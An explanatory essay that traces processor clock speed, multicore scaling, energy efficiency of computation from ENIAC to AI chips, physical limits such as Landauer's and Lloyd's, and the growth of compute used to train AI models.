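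### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, V_t. The threshold has to fall along with the supply voltage, because the current depends on the difference between the two, and a transistor whose supply is barely above its threshold is slow. But some current leaks through even when the transistor is off:

I_off = I₀ × 10^(−V_t / S)

I₀ is a constant for a given transistor. S depends on the thermal energy of the electrons and is at least 60 millivolts in a conventional transistor at room temperature. Shrinking the transistor does not reduce S. With S at 60 millivolts, the leakage doubles each time designers lower the threshold by 18 millivolts.

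*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) says that Dennard scaling overlooked leakage and the threshold voltage. This hardly mattered while thresholds were high, because at 0.6 volts the leakage formula gives a current as small as a ten-billionth of I₀.

Under the roadmap that Kahng presented, the supply voltage of fast processors would fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.7 in 2007, and the threshold voltage from 0.19 to 0.05. The projected result was a hundredfold rise in leakage, or 6.6 doublings in six years. Transistors leak even when idle, so a chip with hundreds of millions of them would have wasted much of its power. Manufacturers kept the supply voltage near one volt instead.

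If the voltage stays fixed and the clock still speeds up by k, the power each transistor uses, CV²f, stays constant instead of falling. Power per unit of area then rises by k², doubling every generation. To keep power per unit of area constant, designers would have to slow the clock by 30 percent each generation or leave part of the chip idle. In practice, small reductions in voltage and better power management let them keep the clock speed roughly the same.

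Horowitz (2014) points out that manufacturers never lowered voltage as fast as Dennard scaling required, so power density had been growing for years before the clock stalled. The 4004 used about half a watt. By 2007, processors had settled at about 120 watts, roughly as much heat as a desktop computer could remove at a reasonable cost. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded that power had become the limiting constraint on the speed of a single processor.

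### Single-processor performance by period

A processor's speed on one task also depends on how much work it does per clock tick, so its performance can improve even if its clock speed doesn't. The opening chapter of John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook on computer architecture, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), divides the history of processor performance into five periods, based on scores on SPEC's integer programs. The table adds doubling times and numbers of doublings calculated from the chapter's growth rates.

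| Period | Performance growth per year | Doubling time | Doublings | Clock growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | 2.3 | under 15% |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 20 months | 10.3 | almost 40% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | 2.4 | under 2% |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | under 0.7 | under 2% |
| 2015–2018 | 3.5% | 20 years | 0.15 | under 2% |

Performance doubled almost 16 times in these forty years, and nearly 13 of those doublings came before 2003. In the fastest period it doubled ten times. About eight of those doublings came from faster clocks, and the other two came from processors doing more work per clock cycle.

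Designers got more work out of each clock cycle by starting several instructions at once and guessing which ones a program would need next. Each further gain in speed took steadily more chip area. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, cites a rule of thumb from his Intel colleague Fred Pollack that a new design with twice the area of the old one is only about 1.4 times as fast.

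The rate for 2003 to 2011 is probably too high. Hennessy and Patterson warn that the best scores since 2007 come from machines whose software automatically spread the work over several cores. Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024) also found, in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, that libquantum, one of the twelve integer programs in the 2006 version of SPEC, influenced scores far more than any other. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a hundredfold gain on one of the twelve programs raises it by 47 percent, or 0.55 doublings, even if the other eleven run no faster.

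*KHARMA* (2024), which describes software for simulating gas around black holes, gives a more recent estimate. Single-core performance on the PassMark benchmark had grown by 0.12 doublings a year since 2008, or about 9 percent a year. That is one doubling in eight years, much slower than before 2003 but more than twice the rate in the last row of the table. The tests are different, and the last row covers only three years, which is too short to support a forecast of one doubling every twenty years.

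Gains in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed too. Thompson (2020) reports that they fell from 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 to 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013, which lengthened the doubling time from 21 months to nine years.

### More processors and Amdahl's law

In 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas and Jayhawk, two fast single-core processors, and turned to chips with several cores, which can do more work for the same power. If voltage and clock speed fall in proportion, power (CV²f) falls with the cube of the clock speed. A core running at 80 percent of full speed then uses 0.8³, or 51 percent, of the power. Two such cores use about as much power as one at full speed and can do 1.6 times as much work.

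Wang and colleagues show the change in averages for the machines that companies tested with each version of SPEC.

| Version of SPEC | Average clock speed | Average number of cores |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 319 MHz | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 2,220 MHz | 2.4 |
| 2006 | 2,519 MHz | 8.3 |
| 2017 | 2,571 MHz | 16.5 |

Between the 2000 and 2017 versions, the clock speed rose by 0.2 doublings and the number of cores by 2.8. In *40 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, Rupp expected the number of cores to grow in proportion to the number of transistors. On desktop computers it has grown more slowly, from one core in 2004 to 24 in Intel's current flagship, or one doubling every five years. Server processors came closer to proportional growth, with more than a hundred cores by the early 2020s.

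More cores help only if the work can be divided among them. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how much the indivisible part matters. If a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence and the rest divides evenly among N processors, the program runs faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

The speedup from using N processors stays below 1/s, where s is the fraction of the work that cannot be divided, however large N becomes. Take a job that needs 100 minutes on one processor, of which 5 minutes cannot be divided. With 16 processors, the other 95 minutes shrink to about 6, and the job takes about 11 minutes. With unlimited processors it would still take 5 minutes, so it can never run more than 20 times as fast.

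| Processors | Doublings of processors | Speedup | Doublings of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| 64 | 6 | 15.4 | 3.9 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 19.6 | 4.3 |
| no limit | no limit | 20 | 4.3 |

Going from 64 to 1,024 processors doubles the hardware four times but increases speed by about a third of a doubling. Hennessy (2020) concludes that Amdahl's law has ended the "easy" multicore era.

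However, the law assumes that the task stays the same size. People with more processors often take on a larger task, such as rendering a more detailed image. The part that can be divided then grows while the sequential part hardly does, so the fraction s shrinks and the ceiling rises. Graphics chips benefit because they can calculate most points of an image independently.

### The forecasts of 10 GHz

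Intel expected much faster clocks almost until clock speeds stalled. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* reported that in 2000 Intel announced transistors for future processors that would run at 10 GHz on less than one volt. In August 2001, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4* (Grevstad, 2001) reported that an Intel executive said the Pentium 4 design itself should reach 10 GHz. The table compares these and other forecasts with the processors Intel sold. The 2010 figure is the peak speed of a six-core Xeon listed in *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (Hennessy, 2012).

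| Forecast | Expected clock speed | Actual | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel in 1989, for 2000 | over 250 MHz | 1.5 GHz | 2.6 too low |
| Intel in 2001, for the Pentium 4 | 10 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 1.4 too high |
| Industry roadmap of 2001, for 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 0.1 too high |
| Industry roadmap of 2001, for 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 3.6 GHz | 1.7 too high |
| Gelsinger in 2001, for 2010 | 20–30 GHz | 3.6 GHz | 2.5–3.1 too high |

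The 1989 forecast, which Gelsinger helped write, extrapolated twenty years of data and was far too cautious. He recalled this in 2001 when he made another forecast, which turned out to be too optimistic by about as much.

In the same 2001 paper, Gelsinger wrote that power would become a limiting factor and that "business as usual" would not work. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported his warning that chips on their current path would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade. He proposed putting several processors on one chip, which IBM was already doing with its POWER4. His forecast of a billion transistors by 2010 was sound. He was also right about the heat problem and its remedy, but he did not expect heat to stop clock speeds from rising.

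### A sudden stop or a change of method

One reading of this episode is that a long trend can stop with almost no notice. If clock speeds had followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 5.7 GHz, their growth rate would have fallen by a quarter at 1.5 GHz and by half at 3 GHz. But the Pentium 4 went from 1.5 GHz at the end of 2000 to 3 GHz in 2002, as fast as the average since 1986, so an analyst with only the data would have seen no slowdown. Thompson extends the line from 25 MHz in 1985 through 3 GHz in 2002 to about 270 GHz in 2018. A typical fast chip that year had six cores at 4 GHz, so the extrapolation was six doublings too high after 16 years.

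The other reading is that a new method replaced an exhausted one, as Kurzweil's theory of successive technologies predicts. In the figures from *KHARMA*, the performance of a processor with all its cores grew by 0.40 doublings a year, more than three times the rate for a single core, and the peak performance of GPUs grew by 0.49. Denning (2017) found that the fastest computers became a trillion times faster between 1965 and 2015, doubling every 1.3 years, although heat had stopped the rise in clock speed well before 2015. However, a fifty-year average can hide a slowdown in the last few years, and supercomputer builders can also raise performance by buying more processors.

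Clock speed stopped rising, and the time needed for a task that cannot be divided among processors now falls slowly. Total throughput continued to grow, so a forecaster who had predicted operations per second without saying how engineers would achieve them would have done much better than one who predicted clock speed.

Extra cores only partly made up for the slowdown in single processors. Whole processors now double their performance about every 30 months, compared with 20 months for single processors before 2003. Programmers also have to divide the work among the cores themselves to benefit. Even if a program had used all six cores of Thompson's 2018 chip perfectly, their combined 24 GHz would have been 3.5 doublings short of the old trend, not counting any gains in work per tick. Extra cores also produce heat, so once a chip reaches its power limit, its throughput can double only if the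 energy per operation halves.

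## Computation per unit of energy and the physical limits

Calculations per joule have doubled roughly 47 to 49 times since 1946 if the count ends with an ordinary processor, and about 54 times if it ends with an AI chip. Physics sets a firmer limit on this quantity than on transistor counts or prices, because erasing information always releases a minimum amount of heat.

### Koomey's series from 1946

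The longest record of computing efficiency starts with ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer that the US War Department announced in February 1946. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, took most of their performance figures from Nordhaus's index and matched them with power figures for 76 machines. They divided the number of computations a machine could do in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. They avoided using the ratings printed on power supplies, which are usually two or three times the real consumption and would have shifted the count of doublings by 1.0 to 1.6.

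ENIAC did about 18 computations a second on 150 kilowatts, or 437 per kilowatt-hour. Each computation, which is a unit of Nordhaus's index rather than a single addition, took about 8,200 joules. A 2008 MacBook did 13.3 billion computations a second on 28 watts, using about two billionths of a joule for each. The laptop therefore did 3.9 trillion times as many computations per unit of energy, an increase of 41.8 doublings in 62 years.

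A line fitted to all 76 machines gives a doubling time of 1.57 years. This trend is now called Koomey's law. The group also fitted separate lines to shorter periods.

| Period | Machines | Doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1958, vacuum tubes | 10 | 1.35 years | 8.9 |
| 1958–1963, change to transistors | 19 | 1.18 years | 4.2 |
| 1963–1981, later transistor machines and first chips | 5 | 1.55 years | 11.6 |
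| 1981–2009, microprocessors | 45 | 1.53 years | 18.3 |
| 1946–2009, one line | 76 | 1.57 years | 40.1 |

The four periods add up to 43 doublings, three more than the single line gives, because separately fitted lines do not meet at their ends. The early rates are much less certain than the total. Between 1959 and 1961, the most and least efficient new computers differed by a factor of about a hundred, and the 95 percent confidence interval for 1958 to 1963 runs from a doubling every seven months to almost no growth. The data include only five machines from 1963 to 1981.

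Kurzweil's figure of "about 32" doublings also fits energy efficiency, at about the date he gave it. Two machines from 1993, a small IBM desktop and a Sun server, were 33 doublings more energy-efficient than ENIAC.

Efficiency and speed rose together for most of this period because smaller transistors improved both. The performance of a personal computer doubled every 1.45 years and its computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.49 years, so a desktop computer's power use at full load hardly changed.

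### The slowdown after 2000

The data in the 2009 report contain a sign that progress had slowed, which the report did not mention. The eight machines from 2001 averaged 1.0 × 10^14 computations per kilowatt-hour, and the five from 2009 averaged 7.8 × 10^14 (both geometric means). That is 2.9 doublings in eight years, compared with 5.1 at the long-term rate. The change was not visible in the line fitted to 1981–2009 because most of that period came before 2000.

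Koomey revisited the data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that energy efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000. Measurements from the chip maker AMD for 2008 to 2016 match this trend almost exactly. Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Over ten years, efficiency grows 82-fold at the old rate and 14-fold at the new one.

These rates describe computers at full load, but most computers spend little time at full load. In 2009, Koomey and colleagues estimated that ordinary business servers did so 5 to 15 percent of the time. Koomey argues that efficiency in typical use is the better measure for such machines, and it improved faster than peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016 because designers reduced the power that idle machines use. Reducing idle power saves little energy in AI chips that run near full load all day.

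If the 2.6-year doubling time has lasted until 2026, ordinary processors have gained another six or seven doublings since 2009, bringing the total since ENIAC to between 47 and 49.

### Supercomputers and AI chips

The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by how many 64-bit operations per second they perform per watt while solving a large set of linear equations. JEDI, a German machine, led in June 2025 with 72.73 billion, the same figure as in November 2024 (TOP500, 2025). KAIROS in Toulouse has since taken first place with 73.28 billion and still led in November 2026 (ITPro, *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, 2026). The record therefore rose by less than 1 percent in two years.

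That is weak evidence of a physical limit. ITPro blames the lack of new machines on AI companies, which buy most of the best chips and memory. Chip designers have also lost interest in 64-bit arithmetic, which AI does not need. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that AMD's best chip of 2025 did 63 times as many 64-bit operations per second as Nvidia's.

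Size also affects energy efficiency slightly. TOP500 (2026) notes that small machines have an advantage over large ones built from the same parts. The speed and power figures in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) imply that the largest machines perform between 26 billion (Aurora, in the United States) and 63 billion (Jupiter Booster, in Germany) operations per second per watt. The world's fastest, China's LineShine, reaches 52 billion with ordinary processors and no GPUs.

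The measured rate for AI chips depends heavily on the starting date. Del Sozzo and colleagues tracked Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that 16-bit operations per watt of each year's best chip doubled every 1.57 years, which is coincidentally the same as Koomey's original rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for GPUs and Google's TPUs.

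Both trends include one-off gains, such as those from Nvidia's addition of 16-bit circuits in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017. By Nvidia's specifications, the V100 of 2017, the first chip with tensor cores, did 4.2 × 10^11 16-bit operations per joule, and the B300 of 2025 does about 2 × 10^12. That is 2.3 doublings in eight years, or one every 3.5 years. The B300 does even more operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, which the V100's tensor cores could not process. But for 16-bit operations, efficiency has doubled more slowly since 2017 than in Koomey's figures for ordinary processors.

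| Comparison | Years | Doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC to MacBook | 1946–2008 | 41.8 | 1.5 years |
| Cray-1 to KAIROS, supercomputers | 1976–2025 | 26.5 | 1.8 years |
| Average machine of 2001 to that of 2009 | 2001–2009 | 2.9 | 2.8 years |
| V100 to B300, 16-bit operations | 2017–2025 | 2.3 | 3.5 years |
| ENIAC to B300 | 1946–2025 | 54 | 1.5 years |

The last row mixes two units, a computation in Nordhaus's index and a 16-bit operation. It also probably overstates progress by a few doublings, because it compares a complete computer at the start with only a specialized chip at the end. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) goes further than any of these figures, concluding that shrinking transistors now brings almost no further energy savings.

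### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat. A box containing a single gas molecule illustrates why. A partition divides the box in half, and the molecule represents 0 if it is on the left and 1 if on the right. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 without knowing what it was. To do this, an operator removes the partition and slowly pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.

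A gas of one molecule in a volume V has the pressure kT/V, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Compressing it from V to V/2 at constant temperature takes the work

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

The molecule's energy depends only on the temperature, so it has not changed, and all of this work leaves the box as heat. The second law of thermodynamics gives the same result for any device. Erasing a bit turns two equally likely states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

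At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the limit is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules per bit. A chip running at 350 kelvin has a limit 17 percent higher, a difference of 0.2 doublings.

The distance of a chip from this limit depends on how many bits it erases in each operation. If an operation uses the energy E and erases b bits, the number of doublings left is

n = log₂(E / (b × kT ln 2))

The B300 uses about 5 × 10^−13 joules per 16-bit operation, 174 million times the energy needed to erase one bit.

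| Bits erased per operation | What the number assumes | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lowest whole number | 27.4 |
| 16 | Two 16-bit numbers go in and one comes out | 23.4 |
| 1,000 | Every logic gate in a multiplier loses about a bit | 17.4 |
| 5,000 | Every transistor in a multiplier loses a bit | 15.1 |

For conventional circuits, 1,000 is the most realistic of these numbers. A gate that computes "A and B" has four possible pairs of inputs and outputs 0 for three of them, so an output of 0 is not enough to work out the inputs. If the four pairs are equally likely, the gate loses 1.19 bits of information on average. A simple 16-bit multiplier has about 4,800 transistors, or roughly 800 gates, so it loses about 950 bits each time it runs.

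Reliable switching takes more energy than the Landauer limit. Heat makes electrons jump over an energy barrier of height E with a probability of about e^(−E/kT), which is one half when the barrier is kT ln 2. If 10 billion transistors on a chip each switched a billion times a second, about 40 switches would go wrong every second with barriers of 40 kT, and one would go wrong every four months with barriers of 60 kT. In MIRI's interview *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), the computer engineer puts the range for reliable operation at 40 to 100 kT, which is six to seven doublings above the Landauer limit. He adds that the industry's roadmap at the time went no lower than about 50,000 kT per operation with typical lengths of wire, which is 16 doublings above the Landauer limit.

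An older estimate gives a similar result. The physicist Richard Feynman calculated in 1985 that computers of that time could in theory become 10^11 times more efficient, a gain of 36.5 doublings. According to Koomey and colleagues, about 15 of those had happened by 2009. Given the slower rate of doubling since then, about 15 would remain in 2026.

### Why ordinary silicon circuits should stop earlier

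Nearly all processors use CMOS circuits, which pair n-type and p-type transistors and represent each bit as an electric charge. Switching a bit from 1 to 0 drains the charge and turns its energy into heat. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far this design can go. They considered 4-bit operations, the least demanding format that AI programs can plausibly use, and divided the energy of each into two parts:

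E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first part is the energy of switching transistors, where Q is the heat per switch and N is the number of transistors that switch. The second is the energy of charging the wires between them, where C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L is the average length of wire per transistor and V is the supply voltage. The model gives N the same range in both parts because it assumes that each switching transistor charges at least one wire. Leakage hardly matters in the model, since the leakage measured in FinFETs implies about a hundredth of a watt for a chip of 80 billion transistors. The same number of older flat transistors would have leaked about 520 watts.

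For each quantity, Ho and colleagues chose the best and the worst value that they considered possible for a fully optimised chip.

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case | Width of the range in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch | 3 × 10^−20 J | 10^−18 J | 5.1 |
| Transistors and wires per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 6.6 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^−11 F | 2 × 10^−10 F | 3.3 |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | 3.9 |
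| Supply voltage, squared in the formula | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | 5.2 |

The lowest estimate of the number of transistors is based on a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300. About a tenth of them switch in any one operation. The highest estimate allows ten times as many transistors for control and assumes that all of them switch. In theory, the voltage could be as low as 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues considered that unusable outside a laboratory, because a transistor would then pass only about four times as much current when on as when off.

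At the logarithmic midpoint of every range, switching and wiring take about the same energy, 5.2 × 10^−17 and 5.5 × 10^−17 joules respectively. Ho and colleagues then drew random values from the ranges many times. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or 2.3 doublings.

To compare this with Nvidia's H100, which does 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, they assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, as it does in a simple multiplier. The ceiling for 16-bit operations is then 2.9 × 10^14 per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. That leaves 7.7 doublings, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 5 to 10. The central estimate for the B300 is 7.2 doublings.

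The number of doublings left depends on how operations are converted between bit widths. On existing chips, halving the number of bits roughly doubles the number of operations rather than quadrupling it. By that rule, an H100 with 4-bit circuits would do 5.6 × 10^12 operations per joule, which is 9.7 doublings below the ceiling.

Other parts of the model look generous. Its upper limit on wire length is based on neighbouring gates being 38 nm apart, which was the industry's projection for 2037, and imec's 2026 roadmap has 39 nm in 2038. If the spacing stays there, the middle estimate falls by 1.3 doublings. The model also leaves out most of the energy of moving data. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (10^−15 joules), but reading a single bit from external memory takes about 5,000. Fetching one 16-bit number takes as much energy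 as about 530 operations, so a chip has to use each number it fetches many times.

Moving data has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per watt took 3.92 years to double, two and a half times as long as 16-bit operations. If a fifth of a system's energy went into moving data and that part did not improve, cutting the energy used for arithmetic to zero would make the whole system only five times as efficient, a gain of 2.3 doublings.

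### Newer evidence and the cost of electricity

More recent publications mostly suggest that the easy gains are running out. Koomey's *What's next for computing?* (2026) presented the first results from a processor database that his firm is building with MIT. The average number of transistors on an ordinary processor is doubling more slowly than every two years, but record-setting AI chips hide this slowdown. Koomey still sees room for improvement from smaller switches and better software.

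According to a report by the US National Academies, the overhead around each calculation in AI chips has dropped to less than 10 percent. Removing the rest would add at most 0.15 doublings. Ho and colleagues had found more room for improvement. They calculated that the H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation per clock tick, which they estimated was about ten times as many as necessary, even after allowing for the chip's other tasks. Both figures can be right because a transistor that does not switch uses almost no energy.

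The same report forecasts that the next generation of hardware will reach 100 trillion operations per second per watt. If these are 4-bit operations, that is 5.6 doublings below the central estimate of the CMOS limit. Peak figures like this usually overstate a chip's efficiency in practice, so the real gap is probably larger.

Ho and colleagues made their estimate partly for AI forecasting, because a ceiling on efficiency also limits how much computing a given budget can buy. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. At peak speed throughout, it would do 4.8 × 10^18 operations for each dollar spent on the chip and its power. At the CMOS efficiency ceiling, a dollar of electricity would pay for 1.0 × 10^22 operations. Operations per dollar could therefore double about 11 more times from the H100's level,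 but only if chips eventually cost nothing. At the recent rate of one doubling every 1.7 years, that limit would be reached in the early 2040s, though uncertainty in the model could move the date several years either way.

This ceiling applies at a fixed electricity price. Cheaper electricity would raise it, and so would a computer that did not turn its stored energy into heat.

### Reversible computing

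Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information. A reversible computer keeps enough information that every step could be run backwards. The Toffoli gate, which can be used in such a computer, has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits, A and B, unchanged and flips the third, C, only if A and B are both 1. When C starts at 0, the third output is "A and B", as in an ordinary AND gate, but each combination of inputs gives a different combination of outputs.

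The retained inputs accumulate as the program runs, and erasing them at the end would use the energy that the gate was supposed to save. Charles Bennett of IBM solved this problem in 1973. In his method, the computer calculates the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards until the intermediate results are gone and only the answer remains. This takes about twice as many steps and needs memory for the intermediate results.

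The circuit must also recover the energy stored in its charges. An ordinary circuit connects a wire of capacitance C directly to the supply voltage V, and a full cycle of charging and discharging turns CV² into heat. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, which must be long compared with the circuit's natural delay RC, the loss during charging is only about

E = (RC / t) × CV²

where R is the resistance. Doubling t halves the loss, so each doubling of efficiency costs half the speed. A designer can restore the throughput with twice as many circuits, but these cost money and leak current while they work. Ho and colleagues left such circuits out of their estimate and noted that they would need a substantial redesign, because signals must arrive in step.

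At present prices, it is not worth giving up speed to save energy through reversible computing. An H100 chip costs ten times as much as its electricity. If a reversible version ran at half the speed and used half the energy per operation, the chips for a given amount of work would cost 20 units instead of 10, and the power would cost 0.5 instead of 1, so the total would almost double. Reversible computing becomes attractive if chips get much cheaper or if a data centre cannot obtain more power at any price.

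Working hardware is still experimental in 2026, and commercial AI processors remain irreversible. Researchers at Yokohama National University have built a small processor from superconducting circuits that switch gradually in this way, but it has to run at about 4 kelvin. Cooling does not get around Landauer's limit, because even a perfect refrigerator needs at least 70 joules to remove one joule of heat at that temperature, which cancels the gain from a smaller kT. The start-up Vaire Computing has made silicon test chips that recover part of their energy at room temperature.

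### Lloyd's limit and the 116 doublings

A much more distant limit applies to speed. Quantum mechanics requires a system with energy E to take at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. The highest possible number of operations per second is therefore

rate = 2E / (πħ)

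In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed that physics allows for an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram. By Einstein's formula E = mc², its energy is 9 × 10^16 joules, which limits it to 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. To reach that speed, the laptop would have to turn all of its mass into energy and use it for the calculation, so it would resemble a contained nuclear explosion.

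Volkan Gurses compared present technology with this and other limits in "How far can we push computing?", an October 2026 article introduced in MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026). *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the article, puts the gap in speed at roughly 35 orders of magnitude, or 116 doublings. Dividing Lloyd's figure by 10^35 gives 5 × 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of one current AI chip.

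According to the article, present chips use less than a million times the minimum energy set by the Landauer limit, which leaves fewer than 20 doublings in energy efficiency. This is correct for a B300 if each 16-bit operation erases at least 174 bits, which is true of any conventional multiplier.

The two gaps are connected, because a computer that erases information cannot come close to Lloyd's speed. If each of the 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, the laptop would give off 1.6 × 10^30 watts, about 4,000 times the output of the Sun. At the B300's 1,100 watts, the Landauer limit allows at most 3.8 × 10^23 erasures per second. Nearly all of the 116 doublings would therefore require a kind of reversible computer that nobody knows how to build.

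| Limit, measured from a B300 | Doublings left | Years at one doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| CMOS efficiency, central estimate | 7 | 14 |
| Reliable irreversible switching, 1,000 bits per operation | 10–12 | 20–23 |
| Landauer limit, 1,000 bits per operation | 17 | 35 |
| Lloyd's limit on speed, one kilogram | about 116 | 230 |

The last column shows how many years it would take to reach each limit if progress continued. A physical limit rules out progress beyond it, but doesn't imply that progress will get that far. Engineers may not find a way to reach it, or nobody may be willing to pay what it would cost. The airspeed record, for example, stopped 18 doublings short of the speed of light.

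The CMOS estimate is more useful for planning because it describes an existing technology whose voltages and wire lengths engineers can measure as they change. It could still be too high, because manufacturers may stop several doublings short due to cost or the energy needed to move data, or too low, because they may replace CMOS with a technology to which the estimate does not apply.

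## Computing used to train AI models since 2010

The computing used to train the largest AI models has doubled far more often than AI chips' performance per dollar or per joule, which has recently taken between 1.7 and 3.5 years to double. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training computing for leading language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months. Better chips explain only about a quarter of that growth, and the rest came from developers spending more on each model.

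### Estimating the operations in a training run

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over many examples. For each example, the computer runs a forward pass, which produces an output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in 2018, used two methods to estimate training compute. Both work for AlexNet, an influential image classifier of 2012. One method counts the arithmetic. AlexNet makes 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, each of which is two operations, and its developers trained it 90 times on 1.2 million images:

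1.2 × 10^6 × 90 × 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 = 4.9 × 10^17 operations

The other method estimates the total from the hardware and the training time. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs that could each do 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second. OpenAI assumed that they ran at 33 percent of this peak, which gives 5.0 × 10^17 operations in total. The two methods often agree closely when both are possible. OpenAI aimed for estimates that were right within a factor of two or three, or 1.0 to 1.6 doublings.

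For language models, a shorter formula is usually enough:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 of 2024 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C is 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* reports that Meta ran 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days. At peak speed the chips would have done 1.0 × 10^26 operations in that time, so they must have averaged about 38 percent of peak, which is plausible.

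These estimates cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. The estimates are also becoming less certain because companies publish less. Epoch AI has little data on the leading closed models after early 2025.

### From 3.4 months to 5.2 months

OpenAI found that training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. That is 18.2 doublings in about five years, or one every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a larger set of models and found a doubling time of 20 months before 2010 and about six months since.

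| Estimate | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, prominent results | 2012–2017 | about 11× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | early 2010s–2022 | 4× | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, ten largest at any time | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, ten largest at any time | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
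| Epoch AI, leading language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

OpenAI's rate was high partly because its data ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used most of its computing to simulate games. When Epoch AI included AlphaGo Zero and a closely related program in a later analysis, those two alone distorted the trend. Growth among the largest models also slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the machines available, so developers could scale them up quickly, but beyond about 10^22 operations they needed dedicated clusters.

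Training compute has grown much more slowly than the 2018 trend would have predicted. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 11.7 doublings above OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, whereas a doubling every 3.4 months would have produced 27. Within two months of OpenAI's publication, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this pace would soon become unaffordable.

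A language model that Johns Hopkins University published in September 2010 took 5.4 × 10^16 operations to train, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 took nine billion times as many, which is 33 doublings in 15 years. Kurzweil counted about as many doublings for computing as a whole between the early 1940s and 1995. Starting instead with a small vision model from May 2010 would give 40 doublings for AI training.

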